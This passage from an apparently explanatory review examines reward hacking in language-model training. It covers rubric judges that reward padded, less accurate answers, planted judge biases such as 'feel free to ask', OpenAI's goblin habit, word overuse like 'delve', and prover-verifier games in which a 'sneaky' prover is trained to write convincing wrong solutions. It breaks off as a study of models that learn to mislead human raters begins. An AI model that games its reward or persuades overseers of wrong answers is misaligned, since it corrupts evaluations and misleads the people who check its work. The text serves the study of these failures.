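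The strong judge's error rate is accurate only if the reference models' verdicts are correct. In a separate test, medical and science experts marked whether answers met particular criteria. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the experts, the strong judge scored about 80 in both subjects, about the same as each reference model. The weak judge scored 76 and 75. Some of the credit counted as the strong judge's mistakes may therefore reflect stricter grading by the reference models.

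### A better judge can still reward worse answers

The second finding is more troubling for anyone who writes rubrics, because the graders usually reversed their verdict when the rubric was removed. On 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three reference models graded each pair with and without the rubric, and both gradings produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. The majority preferred the trained model on 373 of these (86%) with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 (82%) without it. The verdict reversed on 304 prompts.

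The ratings that they gave without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost. The second pair of columns repeats the test on HealthBench, whose rubrics the model had not trained on:

| Quality | Training domain: original | Training domain: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
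| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness was the only quality that clearly improved. Factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and the overall rating all fell. In the training domain, this is reward hacking even in the narrow sense. The evidence from HealthBench is similar but much weaker. Among the prompts with a clear majority preference, graders without the rubric preferred the original model on 57%.

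A more accurate judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. When the researchers classified 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or a particular style. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that the answer was true. A rubric can easily list the facts that belong in an answer about pregnancy, but it can't list every way the answer could be wrong or tedious. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight, while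 the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add these to almost any medical answer without any more knowledge of the question.

The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, so that hard prompts would not distort the results. Answers that met more of the criteria that called for including something were longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met. The extra errors seem to have come from making more claims, each about as likely to be false as before.

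Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. To show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, someone would need to train the same model with more weight on avoiding faults and compare the results. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

The graders without a rubric were instructed to rate each quality in the table separately, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a short accurate answer. The experiment compares a rubric that mostly rewards content with instructions that penalise errors and padding. People might weigh these differently, but the study didn't test which answers human readers preferred. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that a grader with a fixed bias cannot make one score fall while another rises, but a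 bias against long answers lowers scores more as answers get longer.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy has found a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias of their own. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. The first scores an answer against its rubric from 0 to 1. The second checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature, and the reward is

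$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in Gao's formulas.) If the feature is a closing phrase such as "feel free to ask", a mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.6 gets 1.1 when it includes the phrase, and beats a better answer that scores 0.9 without it. The clean score has natural biases too, since a language model produces it. But the researchers can observe separately how much reward comes from the rubric and how much from the planted bias.

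The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and answer medical questions, with four kinds of planted bias that gave a bonus for favoured words, a warm or polite tone, self-praise, or a fixed three-part format. They defined the start of exploitation as the first step at which the average bonus had reached roughly a fifth of its maximum and the feature appeared in a sizeable share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often.

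| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Warm or polite tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical answers | Favoured words ("feel free") | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical answers | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Following instructions | Favoured words ("empower") | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

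The odds ratio measures whether the feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. If 20% of good answers contain self-praise, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If a third of poor answers contain it, the odds are 0.5, and the ratio is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. A ratio above 1 means self-praise was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

Within each task, the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, ordinary training already makes it more common. For example, training that rewards sound advice also reinforces the polite closing that follows it, so the policy produces many examples for the biased judge to reward. Self-praise mostly appears in poor answers, so the clean part of the reward discourages it and the policy takes much longer to discover that the judge favours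 it. This is worrying for writing, because a policy would soon exploit a bias towards something that good writers often do, and the change would look like progress at first.

The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three features in each task. The ratios are also unstable. The ratio for the three-part format was 1.01 over the first 30 steps instead of 0.86. How common a feature is at the start may also matter. Of two other runs, one rewarded a polite tone in the instruction task and the other rewarded the three-part format in medical answers, and the policy never exploited the bias during training in either. The researchers think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover.

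Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. Among high-scoring medical answers, the share with the favoured phrase rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. A developer who read samples every 50 steps could miss the whole transition. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier, at step 70 with an $\alpha$ of 1 compared with step 133 with an $\alpha$ of 0.3. The three-part format spread much more slowly, whatever the size of the bonus. The small policy had difficulty producing it, succeeding only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

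The policies then took tests without the planted bonus. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions:

| Training | After the instruction task: IFBench | After the instruction task: WritingBench | After the medical task: HealthBench | After the medical task: WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 4.5 | 42.8 | 4.5 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 4.4 | 47.4 | 4.1 |
| Favoured words | 27.3 | 3.9 | 44.4 | 4.0 |
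| Self-praise | 23.7 | 3.9 | 36.1 | 3.3 |
| Three-part format | 27.3 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Warm or polite tone | – | – | 43.2 | 4.0 |

Every policy that exploited a planted bias scored lower on WritingBench than the original model, but the bias explains only part of the drop. Training on medical answers without a planted bias lowered the score from 4.5 to 4.1, and adding a bias towards favoured words or a warm tone lowered it by only another 0.1. Self-praise did the clearest damage, lowering the score to 3.3 and making the model's medical answers worse than before training.

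Scores on Arena-Hard, another general benchmark, mostly did not reflect the problem. The self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model grading the benchmark shares some of the preferences that their policies learned to exploit.

### Beyond small models and medical answers

All these experiments trained small models. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and the CHERRL results come from a single model with 4 billion. Medical and scientific answers also suit rubrics better than essays or stories do. A language model almost always judged true quality, and human checks, such as the experts' verdicts on individual criteria, cover only parts of that judgment. In the CHERRL study, two of the researchers marked answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's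 by 0.095 on average.

Legal questions with known answers offer a check that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose training reward rose while its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers also became 86 words longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

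Accuracy declined early in the run. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, while the reward rose. The measured KL divergence was still below 0.01. That figure may be a per-token average, in which case it cannot be compared with the distances in Gao's experiments. If the proxy is bad enough, even a small fraction of the planned training run can be too long.

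In fiction and other long texts, the evidence is more descriptive. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that a policy trained to write very long texts came to use openings such as "Early morning..." because its reward model reliably gave them high scores. The policy also repeated itself in slightly different words, making the repetition hard to detect, and inserted sophisticated terms that added nothing to the content.

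Over-optimisation can also reduce variety without making any single text look bad. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories for prompts from Reddit, and a judge compared each one with a human story for the same prompt. Separately, a language model described the plot, style and tone of each story. Training on the judge's preference alone produced the narrowest range of these features among the methods compared, and the stories furthest from human ones. A reward that scores one story at a time cannot penalise this, because each story may deserve to win its own comparison even if the model's other stories are almost the same.

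## How does a rewarded turn of phrase spread through a model's writing?

In the CHERRL experiments, a policy learned to write "feel free to ask" because the researchers had planted a bonus for the phrase. Outside such experiments, developers usually learn which phrases a reward favours only when those phrases turn up in a model's answers. In April 2026, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from*, which describes how its staff found that a reward had led its models to start mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

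### The goblin case

The investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its answers for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

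The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, mostly in answers written with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, and its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other answers.

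A playful prompt could make a model write "goblin" or "gremlin" more often without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained either word with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the responses with these words higher.

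The account doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the two words had no effect on the reward, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 75 audits, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear whether the word "goblin" itself raised the reward. OpenAI compared whole responses without isolating the word, and responses that mentioned goblins were probably more whimsical in other ways too. Goblins become more frequent in either case, because the update reinforces the whole response.

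### From one personality to the next model

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But as goblins became more common in those answers during training, they also became more common in answers without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin tripled from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the share among other answers might have tripled from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

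Training could have produced the equal proportions by raising the word's internal score by the same amount in every context. A language model converts token scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding 1.1 to a rare token's score roughly triples its probability wherever it might occur. OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, a commentary on the case, points out that such spread requires only reward signals and shared parameters.

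OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen a habit and pass it on:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the word "goblin".
3. The updates make such answers more probable, so the word appears more often in the next answers that the policy writes.
4. Developers reuse some of the policy's answers as examples for supervised training.
5. The model learns to predict those examples word by word, which makes "goblin" more probable still.

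After the fourth step, the habit can persist without the reward. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce a good example in full, including a mention of a goblin that had nothing to do with why the example was good. The KL penalty can then help preserve the habit in the next round of reinforcement learning. If the starting model already mentions goblins, a policy that stops mentioning them moves away from that model, and the penalty lowers its reward.

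A search of GPT-5.5's supervised training data found many examples containing the two words. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other habitual words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblins then became less common in the answers of GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that forbids talk of goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession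 after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), OpenAI published its account after users noticed the instruction and began discussing it.

The best evidence that the habit can outlast the personality is that it persisted in GPT-5.5. This doesn't show how much the reused examples contributed, because GPT-5.5's early training may also have included the faulty reward. Separating the two effects would require training one model with the reward and another with only the reused examples.

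The written account also gives only relative changes. A rise of 175% could mean that "goblin" went from 4 answers in a million to 11, which hardly any reader would notice, or from 4 in a hundred to 11. The account gives no margins of error and doesn't report how much higher the reward scored answers that mentioned creatures.

### Does human feedback explain "delve"?

OpenAI could inspect its own rewards, but outsiders have had to infer the causes of older habits. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. This excluded words such as "omicron". They kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human authors did when it wrote abstracts from summaries of their work. This left 21 words, including "delve", "intricate"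 and "underscore".

Juzek and Ward looked for text in which these words were already common, since the model could have picked them up from such text in pretraining. They checked preprint abstracts, news, Wikipedia and PubMed itself, and found the words far less often than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" comes from the English of the workers who give feedback, such as Nigerian English, but found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. Neither check is conclusive, because outsiders don't know exactly what ChatGPT was trained on, and the samples for most varieties had only about a million words, too few to measure a word that occurs a few times per million. Juzek and Ward suspect that training data has some influence.

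They then measured how predictable the abstracts were for two versions of Llama 2, with lower scores meaning more predictable. For the version without post-training, human and ChatGPT abstracts scored about the same, at 1.62 and 1.63. For the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable, at 0.89 compared with 1.05 for the human ones. Post-training had therefore moved Llama towards text like ChatGPT's, though this may have had little to do with the 21 words.

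A small study with raters in India was inconclusive. When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, raters tended to prefer the version without any of the 21 words, perhaps because they already associated "delve" with chatbots. They had no clear preference for the other abstracts. The researchers had also made ChatGPT insert the words, so an abstract might contain "surpasses" even if its study hadn't outperformed anything.

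Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved on this design. They gave two versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest. The Base version had no post-training, while the Instruct version's post-training included learning from human preferences.

| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
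|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The Base version wrote 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means only one or two uses, and the exact ratios for such rare words are unreliable. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct version kept to the subject. The overall pattern is much more reliable. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version did, and it also used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in their own second halves.

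To test whether people prefer such words, the researchers had the Instruct version write hundreds of variants of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded variants with well-known chatbot words such as "realm", then chose 30 pairs of about equal length in which one variant had many of the newly identified words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded 187 participants, mainly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. People chose the variant with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

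That preference is too slight for a rater to notice, although chance is unlikely to explain it. Under the Bradley–Terry model it corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. Training can amplify it into a habit that users notice, and the size of the effect depends on the KL penalty. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of the variant with more of the words, relative to the other variant, rises by a factor of about 2.6. With $\beta$ at 0.03, the factor is about 25. If developers train three models in turn, each starting from the last and with the same preference in the data, the factor of 2.6 compounds to about 18.

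This still doesn't prove that human feedback is the main cause. The Instruct version also had instruction tuning, which Juzek and Ward didn't test separately, although they know of no evidence that it leads to overused words. The paired texts may also have differed in sentence structure. In pairs where the richer variant contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people chose that variant only 46.6% of the time. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites Juzek and Ward as finding that preference training is the most likely origin of these words, but they conclude only that overuse is "at least partly" due to it.

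The same Korean study describes a later comparison by Juzek, in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages. A preference learned mostly from English feedback may have carried over into other languages, or the model may write formally in all of them.

Models may pick up some habits in pretraining, even if pretraining can't explain how frequent those habits become. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the figure "It's not X, it's Y" and suggests that models first learn it from advertising copy and motivational posts, which are full of it, and that human feedback then makes it more frequent. The paper presents this account as an inference, since it doesn't compare models before and after preference training.

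### Familiar text and lost variety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general bias in what raters choose. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to believe it more readily. If raters do the same, they will favour conventional answers even when unusual ones are just as good. The researchers call this typicality bias and write the reward as

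$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a model without post-training, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The model's probability for an answer stands in for how typical the answer is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer answers with matching correctness ratings and checked whether raters had found the more typical answer more helpful. Raters had, and $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from another model.

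Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a model tells three equally good coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescaling them gives 66%, 24% and 11% if $\gamma$ is 2. If $\gamma$ is 6.7, the first joke's share is 97%. In the paper's example, a chatbot is asked for a coffee joke five times and each time replies that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. This can happen even if the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't help.

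The evidence for the direction of the bias is stronger than the evidence for its size. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.57 and $\beta$ to 0.1 does give a $\gamma$ of 6.7. But the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If they averaged over tokens, the matching $\alpha$ for a 20-token joke is 20 times smaller and $\gamma$ is about 1.3, which raises the first joke's share only from 50% to 55%. The paired answers also match only in correctness. Clearly written answers are probably more typical than muddled ones, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for clarity.

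Typicality bias also can't fully explain words like "nuanced". Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 makes common choices more common and rare ones rarer, but Llama almost never wrote "nuanced" before post-training. For a rare word to become a habit, something must reward the word itself or the style it belongs to, as the Nerdy reward did with goblins.

The lost variety seems to be partly recoverable. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes instead of one. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many possible answers. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the method's original prompt reached 77.6% coverage, while a plain request for all the answers reached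 92.8%.

Not every kind of post-training narrows a model's range. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models start out more varied than the text they should imitate, and that supervised training can correct either too much variety or too little. This fits the view that supervised training passes on whatever its examples contain, including any mentions of goblins.

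### Measuring repeated phrases

Measuring overuse takes many texts because it depends on how often a phrase appears. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had each of several models write 2,000 pieces in response to creative writing prompts from Reddit. They divided the frequency of each word and each two- or three-word sequence by its frequency in human writing. They left out common function words, so "heart hammered ribs" stands for phrases such as "her heart hammered against her ribs". Google's Gemma 3 12B used this sequence 1,192 times as often as the human writing did, and the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often.

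The largest ratios are for things people hardly ever write, so they are a poor guide to what bothers readers. "It's not X, it's Y" was at most 6.3 times as common in model writing as in human writing, yet it is one of the best-known signs of chatbot prose, perhaps because it fits almost any subject.

Models in the same family had similar lists of overused phrases, but the lists differed between families, so a developer can't simply reuse a list made for a competitor's model. The lists are weaker evidence about whether all models are starting to sound alike. Juzek and Ward have the impression that ChatGPT and Llama overuse many of the same words, but say this needs systematic study.

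Paech and colleagues also built two tools for removing such phrases. One works while the model is writing. When a listed phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The user can set how strict it is, so that a model asked for an essay on tapestry weaving can still write "tapestry" if no other word is nearly as probable. The backtracking slows writing by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

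The other tool, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), trains the model to avoid the phrases. Each training example stops just before a listed phrase would begin. Training then lowers the score of the token that starts the phrase, raises the scores of several alternatives and holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, "Elara" loses to "Nadia", "Freya" and others. The researchers compared this with DPO, using the same examples and a list of 8,000 phrases:

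| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Removing the clichés with DPO made the vocabulary a quarter less varied and the stories much worse. DPO raises the score of only one alternative per example and keeps widening the gap after that alternative outscores the cliché, whereas FTPO stops when the gap reaches a set margin. Language models graded the writing, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the test.

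### Why a reward for one answer misses the habit

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the occasion requires. By this definition, nobody can identify a tic from a single use. A judge that reads each answer separately may be right to rate a goblin metaphor as charming in each of a million answers, and still miss the tic.

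A simple example shows why training then overshoots. Suppose a phrase adds 0.1 to the reward of any answer that contains it, and a share $p$ of all answers do. The average reward rises by $0.1p$, which is highest when every answer has the phrase. Now suppose readers tire of the phrase as they keep meeting it, which lowers the benefit by $p^2$. The real benefit is then $0.1p - p^2$, which peaks when 5% of answers contain the phrase and falls to $-0.9$ when all of them do. The reward $r(x,y)$ doesn't account for this fatigue, because it is a function of only one prompt and one response, and the fatigue depends on how often the policy uses the phrase across all its answers.

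Comparing several drafts of the same answer doesn't solve this. Drafts with the phrase have an advantage until every draft has it. The bonus then cancels out, but nothing reduces the phrase's use. The same weakness appears on a larger scale in the stories that converged on the same plots and tone under a judge's preference.

People face a version of this problem when they write with a model's help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which such help could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar to one another. Each writer had a reason to accept help that left readers of the collection with less variety.

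A training signal can take frequency into account if it is calculated from many answers together. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several such methods, including DivPO, which keeps good but rare responses when selecting training data. Detecting a rare phrase this way requires a large sample. If a phrase occurs in one answer in a thousand, someone who reads 50 answers has a 95% chance of missing it. If its frequency then rises by 175%, as that of "goblin" did, a sample of 2,000 answers would contain it about twice before the rise and five or six times after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 20,000 answers, the counts would be about 20 and 55, a difference very unlikely to be chance.

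## Can readers' understanding be rewarded instead of style?

Most of the rewards described so far score a text or someone's opinion of it. A reward could instead score how much the text improves its reader's understanding. If a cook can explain why her eggs are runny after reading an answer, and couldn't before, the answer should score well whatever its length or vocabulary. Hiring a reader for every draft would make training far too slow, so researchers have mostly used a second language model as the reader.

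### Filling in hidden words

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles without any human summaries to learn from. For each article, a program picks the 15 most distinctive words and blanks out every occurrence. A second model then reads the summary and tries to fill in the blanks, and the summary earns more reward the more blanks it gets right. (The salience score in *Keep it Simple* works in much the same way.)

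Some blanks are easy to guess from the rest of the article. Without a summary, the second model filled in 33% of the blanks correctly, so the researchers subtract that share from its accuracy with a summary. With human summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it filled in 73% correctly, which gives those summaries a coverage score of 0.39. The first 46 words of an article, about the same length as a human summary, scored 0.32. The test can therefore give credit for information that a summary expresses in new words.

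The reward is five times the coverage score plus a fluency score, based on how probable the summary is under a language model trained on news. The coverage score alone would not reward writing pronouns or punctuation, because the program never blanks them out. Longer summaries help fill in more blanks, so the researchers also had to set a word limit.

The policy still learned three shortcuts. It repeated phrases, ran up to the word limit without finishing its last sentence, and fitted article after article into patterns such as "X talks with Y about the Z". Laban and colleagues subtracted 2 points for each of these, which is most of the roughly 2.6 that a human summary would score. To catch the fixed patterns, which can look harmless in any single summary, a program compares the policy's last 100 summaries and applies the penalty when the same word fills the same position in more than half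 of them.

The trained model's summaries scored slightly higher than human ones on both coverage and fluency. But when Laban read 200 of them without knowing which system had written them, 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained a badly constructed sentence, compared with 11% and 7% for one of the supervised systems. One summary of a report that Chile's president had cancelled two summits included the words "Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit". Its coverage score was 0.33, higher than that of a shorter summary that described the event correctly. The names in a garbled sentence can help a model fill in blanks without helping a reader understand what happened.

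### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A better stand-in for the reader would notice when a claim is wrong. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. In the main experiments, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. They call a solution legible if a checker can tell whether it is correct. The training runs in rounds:

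1. The prover writes correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers.
2. The verifier learns to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. The prover's prompt gives it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
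4. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the examples for training the next verifier.

The sneaky role makes the verifier harder to fool. Without it, the verifier's training would include few persuasive mistakes, and the prover could exploit whatever the verifier overrates.

For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for one of them minus the batch average. The reward that worked best was

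$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the prover writes four solutions in the helpful role, and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so the values of $V'$ are 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the first and third solutions are correct, the rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The third solution is correct but earns no more than the wrong ones, because it wasn't clear enough for the verifier to score it highly.

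The formula can favour a wrong solution over a correct one. A wrong solution just above the average, with a $V'$ of 0.2, loses 0.2, while a correct one just below the average loses 1. Kirchner and colleagues knew that this departs from their theory, but a version that always put correctness first trained less well. They suspect this was because the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

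For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover that was rewarded only for correct answers, whether or not anyone could follow the steps. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and included several ways of solving each problem. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured legibility by having 75 people judge solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each, for a total of almost 16,000 judgements. People were slower with solutions from the prover trained only on correctness, and made nearly twice as many errors as with less optimised solutions. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they could check its solutions as well as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems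 than that model did. Its gain in accuracy was about half the gain from training on correctness alone.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can stand in for a human reader during training, but the result depends on the size of the verifier. When the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable, and one solution to a problem about people's ages gave the answer in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not get better at resisting sneaky solutions, and the prover's solutions were hard to read.

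Legible solutions aren't necessarily well written either. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model calculates the father's age, 45, in two short sentences. After five rounds of training, the prover first writes that it will calculate Aliya's age, then that the problem gives it as 3, and it introduces each multiplication before doing it. Every step is easy to check, but few readers would want a whole article written that way.

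### What clarity costs

The loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that in the OpenAI experiment, the prover trained to be checkable reached 60% accuracy, while the one trained only on correctness reached 80%. Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer.

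Kim and Lee's solver, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A single prover that they trained in roughly OpenAI's way got only 22.3%. They point out that this prover could not reason privately before writing its solution, which may explain much of the difference. They did not test the solutions on human readers, but they observed that the translator's solutions became shorter and better organised over time.

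The idea is attractive for writing because a model's working notes and its explanation serve different purposes. But the translator can only be as accurate as the solver. If the solver is right 57% of the time, a perfectly faithful translator would write up a wrong answer for 43% of problems.

Developers also face a simpler trade-off in how they divide their effort. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone raised users' complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I think we just screwed that up." According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he explained that the company had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New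 Version of ChatGPT*, also quotes a reviewer who found the model's tone flatter and its translations worse.

Altman attributed GPT-5.2's worse prose to a choice of priorities and didn't name any reward signal as the cause. Training on checkable answers may have damaged the prose, as it did for the prover that learned to be correct but unreadable, or OpenAI may have done less work on the model's writing.

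### Convincing readers without informing them

Asking people whether an answer convinces them might seem a more direct way to reward understanding. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a reward imitates human approval. They used two tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

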